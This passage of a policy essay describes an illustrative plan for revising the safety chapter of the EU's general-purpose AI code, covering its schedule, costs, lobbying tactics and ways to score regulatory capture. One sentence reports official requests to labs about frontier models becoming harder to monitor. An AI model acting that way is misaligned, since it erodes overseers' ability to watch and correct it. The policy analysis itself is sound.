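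The US has tried something in between. LaCasse describes a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities that the White House and the major labs formalised in September. Its terms are much more specific than the principles. The labs have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent committees to review compliance. Anyone can check whether a lab has a safety team without knowing how its models work. But nobody outside seems to know what happens to a lab that misses a deadline. The White House could announce the consequence before 31 December.

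## A worked drafting plan and how to check the result

A drafting body has to fit all of these safeguards into one schedule. Suppose the AI Office has nine months to revise the safety chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI. Five frontier labs and 200 others take part. Six chairs write the text in pairs, with one pair each for testing, technical safeguards and internal company management. The revision and its numbers are invented to illustrate real drafting problems.

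One problem is deciding who inside a lab answers for risk. Measure 8.1 of the current chapter requires a lab to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on this measure because it needs clarifying the most of the three on the subject. A second problem is that labs use different methods, baselines and reporting formats when they test for biological risks, which makes the results hard to compare, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. In November several think tanks and researchers wrote to EU leaders, urging them to build the capacity to verify labs' claims. Uuk summarises their letter as saying that the most demanding duties rest on what labs declare about themselves.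 The chairs also have to settle the invented measure 4.3, on repeating the biological weapons test.

The chairs decide the wording without a vote by participants. The AI Office and the AI Board then accept or reject the text without editing it.

### The nine-month calendar

The open call for chairs has to happen before the nine months start.

| Month | What happens | Who does most of the work |
|---|---|---|
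| 1 | The AI Office publishes the names and declarations of the proposed chairs for two weeks, and the AI Board can reject any of them. Participants register their employers and clients. The contact log opens. | AI Office |
| 2 | The chairs publish a list of factual questions, such as how long each test takes. Anyone can answer, and labs can show their logs to the independent reviewer in confidence. | Labs, universities, reviewer |
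| 3 | The reviewer reports. The chairs publish the first draft on the last day, with a reason for every change to the present chapter. | Reviewer, chairs |
| 4 | Everyone has four weeks to comment, with a limit of 25 points per organisation. | Participants |
| 5 | Staff sort the comments by argument. The chairs reply, rewrite, and publish the second draft on the last day with a marked-up comparison. | Staff, chairs, review editors |
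| 6 | Everyone has four weeks to comment on the second draft. | Participants |
| 7 | The reviewer checks new claims. The chairs reply and set out every wording they might still adopt. | Reviewer, chairs |
| 8 | Everyone has two weeks to comment on the clauses that might change. The chairs choose between the published wordings and publish the final text. | Participants, chairs |
| 9 | The AI Office and the AI Board accept or reject the text. Labs decide by a fixed date whether to sign. | AI Office, AI Board, labs |

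Participants get 50 working days to comment on one chapter. For the EU's first code they had about 35 for the whole text.

Month 2 is the most unusual part of the plan, because drafters normally write a text before they hear the labs' objections. Asking the labs for facts first gives the reviewer time to check them and puts on record which labs declined to answer.

In month 9 the text is already public, so meetings with the labs can explain it but can't change it. In July 2025, by contrast, the Commission planned last-ditch workshops to present the final code to companies and persuade them to sign, according to *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* by CAIDP, a campaign group. CAIDP added that participants had not yet seen the copyright provisions, presumably meaning the final wording, since all three public drafts had covered copyright.

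### What it costs in staff time

| Who | Assumption | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Six chairs | Two days a week for 39 weeks | 468 |
| Three staff | Full time for 39 weeks | 585 |
| Independent reviewer's team | 40 claims at 10 days each | 400 |
| Six review editors | 10 days each | 60 |
| Appeals panel of three | 5 days each | 15 |
| Ten small organisations | 27 paid days each | 270 |
| Total | | 1,798 |

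In total, the work needs about nine people full time for nine months. At EUR 60 an hour and seven hours a day, that costs roughly EUR 755,000. Chairs and reviewers who understand frontier models will cost more, and doubling their rate brings the cost to about EUR 1.1 million.

The 27 days for each small organisation come from the earlier estimate of 32 hours per working group per draft, multiplied by three groups and two full drafts.

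The sorting is manageable. If 150 participants comment on a draft and make 12 points each, staff have 1,800 points to sort. At three minutes a point, with two people each sorting every point, this takes 180 staff hours. If the points contain 180 distinct arguments and each reply takes half an hour, each chair spends 15 hours replying. That leaves each chair about 55 of the 70 hours available in month 5 to rewrite the text.

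The reviewer's 400-day budget is the figure most likely to be too low. METR needed about 137 working days to answer one question at Anthropic, so 400 days would cover fewer than three assessments of that depth. Ten days is enough to read the logs of a few tests and interview the people who ran them. The reviewer will have to check only the claims that could change a clause.

### If there are only four months

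With 17 weeks, the chairs would first narrow the scope, revising perhaps three measures and leaving the rest of the chapter alone. They would also drop the second full draft. That leaves two weeks to confirm the chairs while evidence comes in, three to write the draft, three for comments, four to reply and rewrite, two for comments on the changed clauses, one to settle the text and two for the AI Office and the AI Board. The reviewer would check about ten claims instead of 40.

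The limits on replies burden outsiders most. An academic who wants to answer a lab's comment on the first draft has ten working days and can address only the clauses that the chairs have reopened.

The chairs should keep the contact log and the evidence rule, and should publish every draft to everyone at once, because these measures run alongside the drafting and add almost no time. They should also keep the last two-week round, despite the time it takes, because without it they would be rewriting clauses in private after comments had closed, as happened at the end of the first code.

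With fewer checks, true claims will fail more often for lack of time. The revised measures should therefore have a date for a full review and stay in force until the review ends. If they expired before then, any lab that preferred the old wording would have a reason to stall the review.

### Five attacks on the plan

In month 2 the chairs ask all five labs how long the biological weapons test takes, and Lab A doesn't answer. With one day left in the month 8 round, it sends 400 pages of logs and says it can't repeat the test within six weeks. Under the evidence rule, this claim can't change anything until the reviewer has examined the logs, and by then the chairs can only choose between wordings they have already published. The weak point is the reviewer's capacity, because a proper check takes two of the three remaining weeks and another lab may also have sent late evidence. If the check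 isn't finished and Lab A is right, the final text will contain a bad deadline. The failure would be visible in the record, because the logs describe tests from before month 1 but arrived in month 8, and the reviewer has marked the claim as unchecked. The AI Office can then formally demand the missing information, and it already asks this sort of question. According to Uuk, its November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

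Three labs submitting identical amendments is the easiest attack to deal with. Staff count the three as one argument, and because all comments go online the day the round closes, anyone can search for matching sentences. But if the labs ask a model to rewrite the amendment as three different arguments, sorting by argument no longer groups them. Someone would have to sort the same table by the change requested instead of the reason given. Eleven apparently separate arguments for changing "six weeks" to "two years" probably have a common origin. They may still be right, so the chairs have to answer the best of them.

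Labs A and B announce in month 7 that they won't sign unless the chairs drop the repeat test. Because this is a revision, the present chapter stays in force if the process collapses, and that may be what the two labs want. So the AI Office should say in month 1 that it will use the last public draft as its guide when it judges companies that don't sign. GovAI notes that the code already informs how the Commission assesses other ways of complying. If the labs believe the AI Office, they gain very little by refusing. They may not believe it, because they know that a 36-person unit would have to examine two unwilling labs in depth. A concession would show up as a clause in the final text that matches none of the wordings the chairs set out in month 7, or as a second "final" text in month 9.

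The attack through a foreign government has already happened once. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Pressures Europe to Ditch AI Rulebook* (2025) reported that the American letter against the first code also went to several European governments. US opposition hasn't softened much since. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, acknowledged US resistance to international AI rules and promised to keep pushing for them. The plan logs the Commission's own contacts clause by clause and requires the chairs to have a reason relevant under the AI Act for every change. But the log doesn't cover a call from an American ambassador to a ministry in a member state, which has a representative on the AI Board. The Board can't edit the text, so the damage would come from a threat to reject it. Outsiders should look for several governments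 raising the same clause within a few weeks, especially governments that showed no interest in it in month 4.

In month 6 a lab offers the chair of the testing group a job. She has to report the talks and stop drafting, and her vice-chair takes over. This rule works only if she reports them. If she says nothing and joins the lab two years later, the rules will not catch her, and possibly they shouldn't, because people change jobs. An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, calls well-paid jobs an easy and legal way for large companies to capture regulators who have behaved "well". Carpenter and Moss give the example of a telecommunications commissioner who left for a regulated company just over a year after casting a pivotal vote in decisions that favoured industry. The one-year bar in this plan would already have expired. They consider capture plausible but unproven in that case.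 Comparing the three drafting groups is the useful check. If unexplained changes in the labs' favour are concentrated in the testing group and stop when the vice-chair takes over, her successor should reopen those clauses.

### Testing the final text for capture

Once the text is final, people will say that the labs captured it. An outsider can check this with Carpenter and Moss's test by looking for a stated public interest, a shift away from it, and industry action that caused the shift. Carpenter and Moss also reserve the word "capture" for rules that industry "consistently or repeatedly" shifts away from that interest.

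People disagree about what the public interest is, but drafters can take it from the statutes that legislators have passed, as Carpenter suggests in ProMarket. For the safety chapter, that means the AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

Comparing a code with the Act takes patience but no technical knowledge. A member of the European Parliament who did this noticed a possible gap on energy. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026), the Act requires providers to keep information on the energy used in developing a model, while the code allegedly allows exemptions. The complaint led the European Ombudsman to ask the Commission to explain, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

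The comparison is harder where the Act is vague. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that in March 2025 members of the Parliament accused the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the agreed law. The people who negotiated a law know what they meant by it, but they are also politicians who may want more than the law gave them. The dispute over discrimination showed that two defensible readings can lead to different lists of risks.

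Suppose the final version of measure 4.3 says "two years" instead of "six weeks". The public interest is that labs find dangerous new abilities before users do, and someone could dispute this by showing that updates never add any. The drafts show the change from six weeks to two years. The contact log records Lab A's request, and the reviewer had found that the test takes four weeks without the wait for a contractor. Together, the public interest, the change in the text and the evidence of Lab A's role make a strong case that the lab weakened this clause.

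If the reviewer had instead confirmed the ten weeks and found that repeat tests never reveal anything new, the case for capture would fail. Lab A would still have lobbied and got its two years, but the change would no longer move the text away from the public interest.

People often see a rule that favours industry and wrongly conclude that industry captured the regulator. In 1927 American regulators declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasters, and scholars long blamed the influence of existing stations. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter describe a study of the records that found essentially no evidence of this. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. They also cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that in very complex fields, regulators who sincerely serve the public can still produce rules that favour industry,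 because they need its information. Frontier AI is such a field. Moss and Carpenter have doubts even about American airline regulation before the 1980s, the case they consider closest to full proof of capture.

### Scoring who got their way

One clause can't show that the labs got their way "consistently or repeatedly", so an outsider needs to look at the whole text. The obvious method is to list every contested provision, write down what each group asked for, and count how often each group got it in the final text. Researchers call this preference attainment.

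The five labs need their own score, separate from the rest of industry. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase* put industry at roughly 20 percent of participants in the first code, and divided it into providers with systemic risk, other providers, companies that build on their models, and the open-source community. A single score for industry would mix the labs with their customers.

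Suppose the labs made 60 written requests and civil society groups also made 60. The final text grants 36 of the labs' requests and 18 of civil society's, so the labs' success rate is 60 percent, twice civil society's 30 percent.

Next, take only the 24 provisions where the two sides asked for opposite things. The same totals can hide very different results.

| | Labs | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
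| All requests | 36 of 60 (60%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Outcome 1: in conflict | 11 of 24 (46%) | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| Outcome 1: not in conflict | 25 of 36 (69%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Outcome 2: in conflict | 21 of 24 (88%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Outcome 2: not in conflict | 15 of 36 (42%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |

In both outcomes, the chairs gave neither side what it wanted on the remaining conflicts. In outcome 1, the two sides did almost equally well when they disagreed. The labs' lead comes from requests that civil society didn't oppose, perhaps corrections to formulas that counted the same computation twice. In outcome 2, civil society did well only on requests that the labs didn't oppose.

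Outcome 1 includes 27 civil society requests that the chairs turned down even though no lab had opposed them in its comments. Many may have gone beyond the Act. But a lab can also oppose a request in a private meeting, so those 27 are worth checking against the contact log.

### Why a high score is not proof

Outcome 2 looks terrible, but the labs might have been right 21 times. The score also depends on the starting point. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, studied 112 disputed issues in EU legislative proposals. They asked Commission officials to place each group's wish, the outcome and the fallback on a scale from 0 to 100. The fallback is what would apply without a new law. A group's score is the distance from its wish to the fallback, minus the distance from its wish to the outcome.

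On tyre noise limits, for example, manufacturers wanted no change, which was also the fallback, so both are at 0. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit, at 100, and the outcome was at 75. The environmental groups score 100 minus 25, or 75, and the manufacturers score 0 minus 75, or minus 75.

Across the whole study, 65 percent of citizen groups gained compared with the fallback, but only 39 percent of business groups did. Most people, including many campaigners, would not expect this. Businesses did better on issues with little open conflict. The study starts when the Commission publishes a proposal, so it misses anything companies had already kept off the agenda. It also measures success, which can come from luck.

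The same arithmetic can reverse the verdict on measure 4.3. On a scale from 0 to 100, the present chapter, which has no repeat tests, is at 0, where the labs want to stay, and civil society's preferred text is at 100. If the second draft stood at 80 and the final text at 60, the labs gained 20 points measured from the draft. Measured from the present chapter, they lost 60 and civil society gained 60. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) confirms that taking the fallback into account changes the results. An outsider should report both measurements, because the first shows who won the drafting and the second shows whether the public is better off than before.

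Some requests also matter far more than others. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that a group that wins only 20 percent of the time may have won everything it cared about. The comment form could ask each organisation to mark its five most important points. Some would choose tactically, but even those choices would give outsiders some information.

He also describes an alternative that compares participants two at a time to see whose wish was closer to the outcome. With 205 participants there are 20,910 pairs for every provision, so it would work here only for a few large groups. The method also penalises anyone who asks for a lot, because it doesn't measure how far they moved the text.

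Asking participants who won is quicker but much less reliable. Dür found that in European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power. Similarly, IAPP reported that industry groups called the first code too restrictive, while civil society thought the drafters had deferred to the companies. Both sides would complain about almost any text, so complaints from both are weak evidence of balance.

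### Evidence that the labs dominated

Dür advises combining methods. Counting each group's wins tends to overstate influence, while tracing how each decision came about tends to understate it, because private lobbying leaves gaps in the record. The contact log and the published reasons would fill many of those gaps.

The timing of private contacts is a good place to start. Suppose the labs discussed 20 of their 60 requests privately with the drafters before the wording was settled. They won 16 of those 20 (80 percent) and 20 of the other 40 (50 percent). The gap is suspicious, but a lab may save its private meetings for requests that rest on confidential evidence, and those could also be its strongest.

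So the outsider reads the reasons for the 16 changes. Suppose 11 have a published reason that the reviewer's findings support. The other five have no reason, or one that the reviewer had contradicted, and in all five, civil society had made a reasonable objection that nobody answered. Those five provisions meet the definition of domination used earlier. Nobody could have identified them from the labs' 60 percent score.

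The workload is modest. If two people separately spend 20 minutes on each of the 120 requests, they need 80 hours in total, plus time to discuss the ones they scored differently.

Nobody could properly score the EU's first code this way, because the AI Office published no list matching requests to changes. Mateus Carvalho had to file a formal request for documents to try to learn which civil society groups had taken part and what they had contributed. Corporate Europe Observatory documented two changes, on discrimination and copyright, but they can't replace a score because campaigners looking for corporate influence had good reason to pick requests that the companies won.

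If an outsider finds five dominated provisions in the revised chapter, the case for scrapping it depends on whether the capture is weak or strong, in Carpenter and Moss's terms. Suppose the revision would have been worth 100 to the public, but costs 40 to carry out and loses 25 to the labs' influence. The public still gains 35 over the present chapter, so the capture is weak, and the AI Office should reopen the five provisions and keep the rest. If the five include both repeat testing and outside evaluation, the loss to influence might be 70. The capture would then be strong, and the public would be better off with the present chapter until someone drafts a new one.
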